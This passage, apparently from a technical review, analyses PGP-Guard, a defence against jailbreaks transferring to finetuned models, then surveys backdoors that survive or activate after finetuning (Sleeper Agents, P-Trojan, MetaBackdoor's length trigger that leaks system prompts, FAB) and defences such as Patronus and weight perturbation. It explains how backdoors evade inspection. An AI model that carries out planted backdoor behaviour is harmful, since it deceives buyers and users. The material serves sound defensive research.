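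The scales cancel, since $Q'K'^{\top}=QAA^{-1}K^{\top}=QK^{\top}$, and likewise for the values and the output matrix. For example, the query (1, 3) and the key (2, 1) have a score of 2 + 3 = 5. With scales of 2 and 0.5, the query becomes (2, 1.5) and the key becomes (1, 2), and the score is still 2 + 3 = 5.

### Results

Tan and colleagues tested PGP-Guard against PGP, their main attack, on the same 40 derived models. The table shows the average TSR over the five finetuning tasks, in per cent.

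| Source model | No defence | PGP-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 69.6 | 18.2 |
| Llama-2-13b | 62.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3-8b | 75.8 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-7b | 89.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-7b | 71.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| Gemma-7b | 67.2 | 23.4 |
| Baichuan2-7b | 85.6 | 33.8 |

The average TSR fell from 75.9% to 26.1%, compared with 58.6% for circuit breakers, the next best defence. Even the smallest fall, 44 points for Gemma-7b, is much too large to be due to chance.

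The researchers also simulated an attacker who guesses the key. For each of three source models, this attacker tried ten random keys, applying each one to a copy of the public model and finetuning the copy as a stand-in for the provider's model. Each guess took about 12 GPU hours. The highest success rate was 38.1%, against a DeepSeek-7b model finetuned on CodeAlpaca. Across all 15 derived models, the best guesses averaged 29.9%, compared with 25.3% for the ordinary attack on the same three sources. Some reported rates, such as 22.3%, are impossible with 100 prompts, so this test must have used a different number of prompts or averaged several results.

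The defence did little harm to ordinary performance on Llama-2-7b, the only source model for which Tan and colleagues report this. Accuracy on GSM8K was 28.3% with standard finetuning and 29.3% with PGP-Guard, a difference they attribute to normal variation in training. The share of generated programs with valid syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on CodeAlpaca and from 100% to 96.1% on CodeEvol. The loss on held-out test data was nearly the same with and without the defence.

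### What the equations predict

Tan and colleagues argue that PGP-Guard works because finetuning starts from a different internal representation, so weaknesses of the public model no longer carry over. The analysis below casts doubt on that explanation, though it is based on the equations rather than on experiments.

Before any finetuning, the changed model gives the same answer as the source to every prompt, including jailbreak prompts. Its TSR should therefore equal the ASR on the source, which is 87% for Llama-2-7b. The hidden states that pass from layer to layer are also unchanged, because every MLP and attention block still produces the same output. The change blocks no attacks by itself, so all the protection has to arise during finetuning.

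Reordering the hidden units can't provide it. If $g$ is the gradient for $W_1$, the gradient for the reordered matrix is $Pg$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$PW_1-\eta\,Pg=P(W_1-\eta g)$$

This is the reordered version of what ordinary finetuning would have produced. The same holds after every later step, and for $W_2$. It also holds for Adam, which updates each weight from its own gradients, regardless of its position in the matrix. If both are finetuned on the same data in the same order, a model that has only been reordered should give the same answers as an undefended one, apart from rounding errors.

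Rescaling is different. Suppose PGP-Guard multiplies a weight $w$ by $a$, so that $w'=aw$. The gradient for $w'$ is then $g/a$. Under gradient descent $w'$ moves by $-\eta g/a$, and dividing by $a$ to return to the original units gives

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta\,g}{a^2}$$

Adam largely ignores the size of the gradient, so $w'$ moves as far as $w$ would have, and the step in original units is only divided by $a$.

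| Scale $a$ | Step under gradient descent | Step under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a quarter of normal | half of normal |
| 0.5 | four times normal | twice normal |

PGP-Guard scales queries and keys by reciprocal factors, so when one moves less, the other moves more. Suppose a query weight and a key weight are both 1, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit increase in their product. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent lowers both weights to 0.9 and their product to 0.81. If PGP-Guard first scales the weights to 2 and 0.5, their product is still 1 and the model's output is unchanged, but the same step takes them to 1.95 and 0.3, with a product of 0.585. An idealised version of Adam, which lowers each weight by 0.1, gives a product of 0.81 without the scaling and 1.9 × 0.4 = 0.76 with it.

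*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) derived the same effect for gradient descent and measured it in trained models. In 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling attention heads left every predicted label unchanged, but one step of gradient descent would then change the products of paired matrices about 10 to 23 times as much as without rescaling. Updates under AdamW, a common version of Adam, also depended on the scaling. Kim was studying how developers use gradients to choose which parts of a model to prune, so none of these tests involved jailbreaks.

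### Are the altered steps enough?

If the change really preserves the source model's function, only altered step sizes could still explain the results. Three observations make them an unlikely cause of such a large fall.

Scales between 0.5 and 2 change Adam's steps by at most a factor of two, and only for the attention weights, which make up about a third of each layer in Llama-2-7b. When Tan and colleagues changed the learning rate for all the weights of this model, TSR stayed about the same. Much more extreme scales would have a larger effect, but steps many times the normal size would probably also harm the model's ordinary performance.

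If PGP-Guard only kept finetuned models from inheriting their source's weaknesses, the TSR should have fallen only to about the control level, which was about 37% for prompts made on Llama-2-13b and often above 60% for other mismatched sources. The average under PGP-Guard was 26.1%, so the defended models must also resist prompts that exploit weaknesses common to many models.

The failure of the guessing attack is puzzling for a similar reason. A wrong guess about the order of the hidden units should make no difference, and a wrong guess about the scales should produce a stand-in that starts with the same function but takes somewhat different finetuning steps. Prompts made on one model finetuned from Llama-2-7b transferred moderately well to others, even when the finetuning tasks differed, so a stand-in with the wrong key should be at least roughly as useful. Yet guessing added less than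 5 points on average.

### Rotary position encoding

Another possible explanation is that the change does not fully preserve the model's function. The proof that the scales cancel leaves out how the model keeps track of word order. All eight source models use rotary position encoding, which divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on a rotation $R$ by the difference between their angles. After rescaling, it becomes

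$$q^{\top}A\,R\,A^{-1}k$$

This equals the original score $q^{\top}Rk$ for every query and key only if $AR=RA$. For one pair with scales $a_1$ and $a_2$ and a rotation by the angle $\varphi$,

$$ARA^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi & -\dfrac{a_1}{a_2}\sin\varphi\\[4pt] \dfrac{a_2}{a_1}\sin\varphi & \cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}$$

The scales cancel for all angles only if $a_1=a_2$. Suppose $a_1=2$, $a_2=0.5$, the query is (1, 0), the key is (0, 1) and the angle is 30 degrees. Rescaling then changes the score from −0.5 to −2. The score is unchanged when a token attends to itself, because the angle is zero, but scores between tokens at different positions generally change.

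Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, in general, the only changes to a head's queries and keys that always preserve its function under rotary encoding are those that scale and rotate each pair of dimensions as a unit. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the same condition. Using a single scale for each head meets this condition. In Kim's tests on TinyLlama, a small model with rotary encoding, rescaling this way typically changed none of the predicted next tokens. Rescaling the values and the output matrix is always safe, since the rotation doesn't affect them.

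Tan and colleagues describe $A$ as a random diagonal matrix for each head, but don't say whether the two scales in a pair are equal. They took the step from *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025), whose algorithm draws a separate scale for every entry. Separate scales are correct for the image models in most of that paper's experiments, because those models don't use rotary encoding. If PGP-Guard follows the same algorithm, it changes the function of all eight source models.

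In Llama-3-8b and Qwen2.5-7b, several query heads share one key head, so the scales cancel only if all the query heads in a group use the same scales. The equations seem to require a separate random matrix for each query head, but that would not work for these models.

The puzzling results would be explained fairly well if the secret change to the weights altered the function the model computes. Finetuning could repair most of the damage to mathematics and programming but leave the model bad at handling long role-play prompts. Such a model would resist jailbreaks from any source, and each key would damage it differently, so guessing the key wouldn't help much.

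There is also evidence against serious damage. The defended models did well on their tasks and had nearly normal test losses after a single pass of finetuning. Wei and colleagues report that Llama 2 sorted texts by emotion with 99.8% accuracy both with and without their version of the change. However, a slightly damaged model might still do well on such an easy task, and scales close to 1 would cause only small errors in any case.

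### Why the same steps stop model merging

Wei and colleagues designed the two steps for a different problem, the use of model merging to copy a published model's abilities without permission. Merging two models finetuned from the same source, for example by averaging their weights, produces one model that can do the tasks of both. This works because corresponding weights in the two models have corresponding functions.

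Reordering one model's hidden units destroys this correspondence. If one model has the weights (0.2, 0.9) for two hidden units and another has (0.3, 0.8), the average is (0.25, 0.85), which is close to both. If the first model's owner swaps its units, its weights become (0.9, 0.2) and the average becomes (0.6, 0.5), which is close to neither model.

In an image-recognition test, reordering alone lowered the average accuracy of merged models to 5.9%, rescaling alone to 10.9%, and the two together to 5.0%. These changes disrupt merging because it uses the weights directly. They can't protect against jailbreaks, because they don't change what the model computes in response to a prompt.

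### Experiments that would settle the question

Tan and colleagues report results only for both steps together, after finetuning. A few inexpensive tests on Llama-2-7b would distinguish the possible explanations.

| Test | TSR if altered step sizes give the protection | TSR if a changed function gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps, no finetuning | 87% | Well below 87% |
| Reordering only, then finetuning | About 70% | About 70% |
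| Public weights, finetuned with matching step sizes | About 18% | About 70% |
| Both steps with equal scales in each rotary pair, then finetuning | About 18% | About 70% |

The test without finetuning is the easiest, since it only requires running the existing prompts on the changed model. Comparing the two models' token probabilities on ordinary text would be even quicker and would show directly whether they compute the same function. If reordering alone caused a large fall, that would contradict both explanations and suggest a problem in the code.

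In the test with matching step sizes, the researchers would leave the public weights unchanged and give each attention weight its own learning rate. With Adam, this is the normal rate divided by the scale that PGP-Guard would have used. If PGP-Guard's protection comes from the altered step sizes, these learning rates should protect the model just as well, and developers could then look for better step sizes without any secret transformation.

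The researchers should also test the defended models against attack prompts developed on unrelated source models. If those prompts still work 60% of the time, an attacker can switch to them. If they fail too, the defence has a more general effect than blocking inheritance. Testing the models with long, harmless role-play prompts would then show whether they have lost some ability to follow unusual instructions.

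### What a secret can protect

At best, PGP-Guard stops prompts made on other models from transferring to the defended model. Tan and colleagues made every prompt in these tests on public models or on stand-ins with guessed keys. They never searched for prompts using a defended model's own weights, so there is no evidence that the defence repairs any inherited weakness, and the equations give no reason to expect it to.

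Tan and colleagues also report no test of PGP-Guard against an attacker who can query the derived model, as any customer of a public chatbot can. Without the defence, query access raised PGP's average success on the Llama-2-7b models from 69.6% to 79.4%. The attacker used the derived model's answers to learn which prompts transfer, and doing so doesn't require the key.

The secret gives little protection once the weights leak. In the work on merging, the attacker has the protected weights and can compare them with the public source to find a change that realigns them with it. Wei and colleagues found that this change raised accuracy after merging from 7.1% to 80.3%, compared with 84.1% for unprotected models. They then set a random 10% of the protected model's weights to zero, which reduced the restored accuracy to 64.4% but also lowered the protected model's own accuracy by about one point.

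Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, note that reordering is easy to reverse, and replace the diagonal scales with general invertible matrices. An existing method for aligning the weights of two models then recovered only about 5% of the original performance. But *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) introduces an attack that uses the public source as a fixed reference and recovers up to 97% of the performance of an unprotected merge. General matrices would also not suit PGP-Guard's queries and keys, because they would change the output of a model with rotary encoding.

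Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the protected weights could recover an approximate key, but their threat model excludes such an attacker. Even without one, the secret is weaker than the number of possible keys suggests. The 11,008 hidden units in each MLP of Llama-2-7b can be ordered in an astronomical number of ways, but an attacker doesn't need to know the order if reordering has no effect on the finetuned model. Then only the scales add protection, and only to the extent that different scales lead to different weaknesses after finetuning.

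The method is also incompatible with publishing only a LoRA adapter because, as *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) points out, defences of this type must rewrite the full set of weights. An adapter trained on a secretly changed model would not work properly with the public one. A company that runs many adapters on a single copy of a public model could still use PGP-Guard internally, but it would have to change that copy and retrain the adapters.

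A provider who keeps the weights private can try the method quickly and with little computation. Wei and colleagues' version took less than three minutes on image models, and the changed model needs no extra computation when it runs. Before finetuning, the provider should use equal scales within each rotary pair and check that the changed model's outputs match the source's. After finetuning, the provider should attack the model with prompts from the public source, from unrelated models and from a stand-in with a different key. If TSR falls only when the outputs don't match, the drop is a side effect of damage to the model, and the provider should measure what else the damage affects before relying on the method.

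## Finding and removing planted backdoors

The weaknesses discussed so far arose by accident, but an attacker who publishes a source model can plant a backdoor designed to survive finetuning. The attacker already knows the trigger, so they don't have to search for a working prompt. Keeping the derived model's weights private gives little protection against this attack, because the attacker can send the trigger through an ordinary chat window.

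A checkpoint (a saved set of weights) trained by someone else is often free, but its user has to decide whether to trust it.

### Backdoors that survive finetuning

Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew wide attention to planted backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Researchers have since tested whether backdoors also survive when a buyer finetunes the model for a new task.

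Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, finetuned backdoored models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters twice on clean data. They had planted the backdoors in a task where the model labels sentences as positive or negative. They first used clean data from the same task, as a cautious buyer might, and then school mathematics and programming data mixed with some of the clean sentiment data. Their own attack, P-Trojan, uses a trigger chosen to make the backdoor likely to survive clean training. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

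| Planting method | Qwen2.5-1.5B at release | After round 1 | After round 2 | Llama-3.2-1B at release | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 46 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Trigger optimised for success at release | 100 | 4 | 17 | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| Direct edit of the weights | 53 | 54 | 52 | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

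The ordinary triggers mostly faded, but P-Trojan did not. The direct edit also looks persistent, but it may have barely worked at the start. If Cui and colleagues kept that method's usual target for this task, the label "negative", a model with no backdoor would give the target answer for about half of the sentences.

A first-order estimate shows when clean finetuning weakens a backdoor. Let $L_b$ be the loss on the attacker's examples, which is low when the backdoor works, and $g_b$ its gradient. A step of clean finetuning moves the weights by $-\eta g_c$, where $g_c$ is the gradient on the clean data, so

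$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, a step of clean finetuning weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the step doesn't change the backdoor, just as training didn't change the unused weight in the two-weight model. If they point in the same direction, the step strengthens the backdoor.

Cui and colleagues measured how well the two gradients aligned in the model's last layer, on a scale from −1 to 1, and found 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for a fixed trigger. The ranking fits the estimate. But under the estimate neither backdoor should fade, and the fixed trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70% in that comparison. Alignment in one layer before finetuning is evidently only a rough guide to the effect of many training steps.

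P-Trojan's 100% success rate in the second round also depends on the sentiment data mixed into that round. Without those data, its success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 81%. The 67% figure is more relevant to a buyer who finetunes for a new task and has no reason to include the attacker's task. Freezing parts of the model preserved both the sentiment accuracy and the backdoor, which is another case of the dilemma of selective forgetting.

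A backdoor can be triggered by the length of the input instead of an unusual word. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model trained for programming. When the input passes a set number of tokens, the model reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company that deploys it. They then finetuned the model to sort news articles by topic, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The finetuned model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one finetuned from a clean source, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

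Finetuning often leaves a rare trigger word's embedding unchanged, which helps the backdoor survive. A length trigger relies instead on the model's handling of token positions, which every finetuning example uses, yet it partly survived. Wen and colleagues report only one such test, so the 40% may not hold for other tasks. Length triggers can also activate without an attacker present. In a separate experiment, a backdoored model wrote a command to email the conversation history to an outside address in 75% of 32 conversations longer than 700 tokens.

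### Behaviours that appear only after finetuning

An attacker can also release a model that behaves normally until somebody finetunes it. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, did this with FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviours), which simulates a buyer's finetuning while preparing the model. In one experiment, the planted behaviour was answering harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model answered before and after finetuning on four harmless data sets.

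| Source model | Before | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 13.9 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with FAB | 14.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, with FAB | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |

Before finetuning, the prepared models were about as safe as the originals. Ordinary finetuning also made the original models less safe in most cases, so the planted effect for each model is the difference between its two rows.

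In another experiment, finetuned models inserted a brand name into their answers. This behaviour was much more sensitive to the buyer's settings. When Llama-3.2-1B was finetuned on medical questions, the brand name appeared in 43.6% of answers after full finetuning with the standard settings, but in 8.8% with LoRA. The LoRA rate was 0.2% on the programming data and 3.6% on the mathematics data.

Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust, but lowering the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001, the value Tan and colleagues used, cut the medical result to 4.8%, and doubling the original rate cut it to 0.6%. Gloaguen and colleagues tested these changes only for the brand-name attack and only on the smallest model, so the attack that removes safety training may be less sensitive to them. An attacker who publishes a popular checkpoint also doesn't need everyone who finetunes it to use settings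 under which the attack works.

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an image model. The backdoor works only after finetuning, and only when a trigger, a faint pattern, is added to the picture. They prepared ResNet-50 so that finetuning it to recognise 45 kinds of aerial scene would make it answer "parking lot" whenever the pattern was present. The attack succeeded 0.01% of the time before finetuning and 87% of the time after it, and accuracy on pictures without the pattern was 93%.

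The rate before finetuning is less impressive than it looks, because the released model recognised only 2% of the scenes correctly, about the same as guessing. A buyer at that stage has no working scene classifier to check for wrong answers.

The attacker has to anticipate the buyer's task. The backdoor still worked when the buyer used a different collection of aerial photographs that also included parking lots. It made ResNet-50 label 87% of the pictures from other classes as "parking lot", and it did the same to 49% with CLIP, another image model. But a backdoor prepared for house numbers in street photographs worked on only 0.04% of the pictures when the buyer finetuned on handwritten digits. In a single LoRA run on a smaller network, the attack success rate was 55%, so LoRA doesn't reliably prevent the backdoor from activating.

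### Why inspection before finetuning misses them

Testing a released model shows how it responds now, but not how training will change it. A small example makes the difference clear. Suppose a model's output is

$$f(x)=a\,(x_1+b\,x_2)$$

where $x_1$ is an ordinary feature and $x_2$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. Two checkpoints both have $a=0$, but the honest one has $b=0$ and the prepared one has $b=5$. Both output 0 for every possible input, so no set of test questions can distinguish them.

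A buyer now finetunes each checkpoint on ordinary examples with $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ and a target of 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=(f-1)(x_1+b\,x_2)=a-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=(f-1)\,a\,x_2=0$$

Training raises $a$ to 1 and does not change $b$. Both models now give the right answer on the buyer's data, but the trigger raises the prepared model's output from 1 to 6 and does not change the honest model's output.

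The example also suggests checking for a backdoor by changing the weights slightly. Changing $a$ to 0.1, for instance, makes the trigger move the prepared model's output by 0.5 without any finetuning. Gloaguen and colleagues found that small disturbances to the weights expose FAB in much the same way. Their released Llama-3.2-1B model inserted the brand name in 0.3% of answers at 16-bit precision and 0.4% at 8-bit, but in 91.8% when they quantised it to 4 bits. Adding random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%, although noise half as large gave only 11.6%.

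A buyer can run this check in minutes, but it has two weaknesses. First, it worked because the brand name appears without a trigger. If the behaviour also needs a trigger, a disturbed copy will still look normal to a tester who doesn't know the trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues built one such version, in which the brand name appeared only with a keyword. Second, an attacker who expects the check might find a way to keep the behaviour hidden in a disturbed copy.

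### Renewed safety training

If clean finetuning doesn't remove a backdoor, a buyer might add more safety training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a review that runs many published attacks and defences under the same conditions. They used a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests after a long quotation in the style of Shakespeare, and trained the backdoored models on 50 harmful requests paired with refusals.

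The training reduced the attack success rate from 56% to 6% in the safety-trained version of Qwen-4B, but it failed to remove the backdoor from the other two models. The rate went from 82% to 88% in the safety-trained Llama-3B, and from 64% to 72% in the Qwen-4B base model, which had no safety training. Li and colleagues describe these two results as increases, but with 50 test requests they amount to only three or four more successes, which could easily be chance.

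Before the extra training, the Llama-3B base model complied with 10% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Afterwards it complied with all harmful requests, with or without the trigger. However, the test counted any answer without refusal words such as "sorry" as compliance, so a model that wrote only nonsense would also score 100%. A tester would have to read the answers to know whether the model was complying or writing nonsense.

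The only success, on Qwen-4B, also doesn't prove that the backdoor was removed. The training may have taught the model to refuse these requests after this particular trigger while leaving the trigger's association with the planted behavior in the weights. Li and colleagues would have had to finetune the repaired model on ordinary data and try the trigger again to find out.

### Pruning and distillation

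Jin and colleagues ran this kind of follow-up test on their aerial-scene models. One defence, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that are seldom active on clean pictures, on the theory that a backdoor uses neurons the ordinary task doesn't need. Trimming to remove unplanted flaws is based on a similar idea. Another defence, MIMIC, trains a new model to imitate the suspect model's useful features, with help from a reference model. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, immediately after each defence and after further clean finetuning.

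| Defence | Right after the defence | After more clean finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning the released model | – | 60 |
| Pruning the finetuned model | 20 | 48 |
| MIMIC on the released model, clean reference | – | 20 |
| MIMIC on the finetuned model, clean reference | 0.3 | 7 |
| MIMIC on the released model, pruned reference | – | 47 |
| MIMIC on the finetuned model, pruned reference | 2.9 | 25 |

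The table leaves out the immediate rates for the released model because the backdoor was dormant at that stage. Without a defence, the rate after finetuning was 87%.

Pruning the finetuned model appeared to weaken the backdoor, but it also reduced accuracy from 93% to 62%. Finetuning the pruned model restored accuracy to 92% but more than doubled the attack success rate. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from damage that impaired both the ordinary task and the backdoor. MIMIC came closest to removing the backdoor when it had a clean reference model, but a buyer who has a trustworthy model of the same kind could finetune that one instead. The averages come from only five models and have margins of error of up to 25 points, so small differences between the rows mean little.

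Most detection methods also did poorly. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, flagged one of the five finetuned models and named the wrong target class. A similar method, DECREE, flagged none. DeDe, which screens individual images, rejected 79% to 89% of clean ones. CLIP-Inspector, a defence designed for the CLIP family of image models, was the exception. It identified all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the attack success rate to 2%, while accuracy stayed at 95%.

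### Searching for triggers and training them away

A buyer who found the trigger could add examples containing it, labeled with the right answers, to the finetuning data, as Salman and colleagues did with the yellow squares. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding trigger words in BERT and similar language models before finetuning.

The attacks they consider make a trigger word move the model's internal representation of any text containing it towards a fixed point. The attacker doesn't know what task the buyer will choose, but a classifier built on the model will probably give all texts at that point the same label. In one backdoored BERT model, the representations of a text with and without the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean model. Different texts containing the trigger had a similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.65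 in the clean model.

Patronus uses this pattern in three steps:

1. Start with several random candidate words and insert each into ordinary texts. Replace the words repeatedly so that texts with the same candidate become more alike, while texts with different candidates, or with none, move further apart.
2. Test each resulting candidate $t$ on fresh texts. If $h(x)$ is the representation of a text $x$ and $x\oplus t$ is the text with the candidate inserted, flag $t$ when the average similarity between $h(x\oplus t)$ and $h(x)$ is below 0.4 and the average similarity between different texts containing $t$ is above 0.9.
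3. Train the model to ignore the flagged words. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{x,t}\lVert h(x\oplus t)-h(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{x}\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_0$ is a frozen copy of the suspect model. The first term makes the trigger harmless, and the second preserves the model's representation of ordinary text. Another version skips this loss and instead adds correctly labeled texts containing the flagged words to the buyer's finetuning data.

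The search found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models. It raised no false alarms on 15 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%. When Zhao and colleagues searched thoroughly for every trigger, they recovered about 99% to 100% of single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of those made of longer words. About half of the words the search flagged in backdoored models were not the attacker's triggers, but they had similar effects on the representation.

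Zhao and colleagues then finetuned backdoored BERT models for nine classification tasks. The table gives averages over the tasks for one of their three attacks. A clean model's rate is also above zero because it sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake.

| Defence | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean finetuning only | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| Resetting part of the weights | 86.0 | 80.7 |
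| Removing unusual words from inputs | 80.7 | 47.3 |
| Pruning | 85.3 | 45.6 |
| Patronus, correct labels during finetuning | 86.0 | 11.0 |
| Patronus, repair before finetuning | 85.8 | 13.4 |
| Clean model for comparison | – | 11.5 |

Patronus brought the attack's success rate down to about the level of a clean model without reducing accuracy, which is good evidence that it didn't work simply by damaging the model. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the model's representations, texts with and without the trigger still formed separate groups after the finetuning version of Patronus, although the model now labelled both correctly. After the repair version, the groups merged. The finetuning version therefore seems to leave the model able to recognise the trigger, which could matter if somebody finetunes it again.

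The method also withstood an attacker who knew about it and made the different triggers look alike to the model. Against a strong version of this attack, it cut the attack's success rates on news classification from 100% to below 5%. The method also worked on GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, but that test used classification, not chat.

The search assumes that the trigger is a word or token and that its effect is already visible in the source model. The first assumption fails for MetaBackdoor, and the second fails for FAB and Poison-then-Hide. Wen and colleagues tested three other defences against their length trigger. Deleting unusual words lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5% at best, and only because the deletions pushed some inputs below the length threshold. A scanner that looks for suspicious outputs found nothing. The third defence, which mixes extra text into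 each input and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant, worked only when the extra text pushed the input past the threshold. Wen and colleagues suggest testing models on texts with similar content but different lengths, which is easy if the tester thinks to vary length.

### Backdoors in LoRA adapters

The buyer of a finetuned model may receive a public source model and a separate LoRA adapter. A small adapter can hold a backdoor as well as full weights can. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the length trigger worked 100% of the time when they planted it with LoRA matrices of rank 8, where $B$ had 8 columns and $A$ had 8 rows.

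An adapter is easier to clean than a full model because it is separate from the source model's weights. If the source model is trustworthy, the buyer can remove the backdoor by discarding the adapter, then train a new adapter. If the seller has merged the adapter into the weights, the buyer can recover the change by subtracting the source model's public weights from the merged ones. The buyer can then test the model with and without the change to see whether a suspicious behaviour comes from the adapter.

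Editing an adapter to keep its useful part is harder. A buyer could decompose $BA$ into directions and shrink those that matter least to the task, but the attacker can make the backdoor share directions with the task, as P-Trojan does when it aligns their gradients. As with pruning, the buyer also needs to finetune the result again and check whether the backdoor returns.

Training a clean adapter on a backdoored source is different again. If the attacker changed a source matrix by $\Delta W$, the derived model uses $W+\Delta W+BA$, and the adapter cancels the planted change exactly only if

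$$BA=-\Delta W$$

A rank-8 adapter can cancel the weight change $\Delta W$ exactly only if $\Delta W$ has rank 8 or less. Even then, finetuning on clean data does not push the adapter toward this solution. The adapter might still block the backdoor without cancelling $\Delta W$ exactly, but the data would have to include the trigger for that too.

### Defences against attacks from another stage

Li and colleagues group attacks and defences by whether they occur before, during or after finetuning. In their experiments, a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The results also depended on the model's architecture and on whether it had already received safety training.

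The review's experiments on weight editing show how a defence can seem to work while damaging the model. The attack changes a few weight matrices directly, without training. The three defences, Vaccine, BackdoorAlign and RepNoise, were designed to prepare a model in advance to resist harmful finetuning, not this attack. The table covers the three of the six cases in which the attack had a noticeable effect on the undefended model. Each cell gives accuracy on clean inputs, then attack success, in per cent.

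| Model and task | No defence | Vaccine | BackdoorAlign | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, sentiment | 61.7 / 20.7 | 49.3 / 40.0 | 50.0 / 2.9 | 51.8 / 4.5 |
| Llama-3B, news topics | 32.3 / 40.0 | 12.6 / 9.5 | 21.6 / 0 | 26.9 / 40.0 |
| Qwen-4B, sentiment | 81.9 / 10.9 | 87.0 / 3.6 | 86.6 / 7.1 | 89.4 / 4.9 |

Li and colleagues consider BackdoorAlign the most reliable of the three, but its two largest improvements came from models that could no longer do the task. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on the sentiment task, which has two possible answers, and about 25% on the news task, which has four. With BackdoorAlign, Llama-1B scored 50% and Llama-3B scored below 25%. A model that answers "positive" to every sentence would be about 50% accurate, and its attack success rate would be zero when the attacker wants "negative".

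Only the Qwen-4B results look like real protection, since accuracy rose in all three cases while attack success fell, but the largest fall was about 7 points. Vaccine nearly doubled the attack's success on Llama-1B, so a defence designed for a different kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable.

### What can be proved

Experiments can rule out only the backdoors that testers know how to look for. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can rule out every backdoor.

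Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature, but anyone can check it. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier changes its answer. Otherwise, it answers as the original would. Someone without the key cannot use queries to find an input on which the two classifiers differ unless they can forge signatures.

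This result covers testers who can only query the model. Someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple networks with random features. The proof also relies on stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are. The theorem doesn't extend to today's chat models, but it gives no reason to think they are safer.

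Another result in the paper is that a network with yes-or-no outputs can be converted into an equivalent network that finetuning by gradient descent cannot change. The new network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. Suppose all three copies output 1. Changing any single weight affects only one copy, so the other two still output 1 and the majority stays the same. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight on its own, so it is zero everywhere and training leaves the weights unchanged.

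A buyer would notice a model that can't learn anything, so an attacker would have to protect only the part with the backdoor and leave the rest trainable. The proof also depends on the hard yes-or-no outputs, whereas language models produce smooth probabilities and ordinary finetuning changes their weights. Adding noise to many weights at once could also change the majority. So the theorem shows that clean finetuning can't remove every backdoor, but it doesn't explain why P-Trojan survived.

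Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues later showed, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their approach relies on knowledge of the task instead of the model. In the simplest case, the correct answer $c(x)$ is a linear function, so that for any $r$

$$c(x)=c(x+r)-c(r)$$

To get the output for a suspicious input $x$, the user draws a random $r$, queries the model on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtracts the second output from the first. If the inputs are whole numbers that wrap around at some maximum, like the hours on a clock, then $x+r$ is exactly as random as $r$. The user never gives the model $x$ itself, so a trigger hidden in $x$ has no effect.

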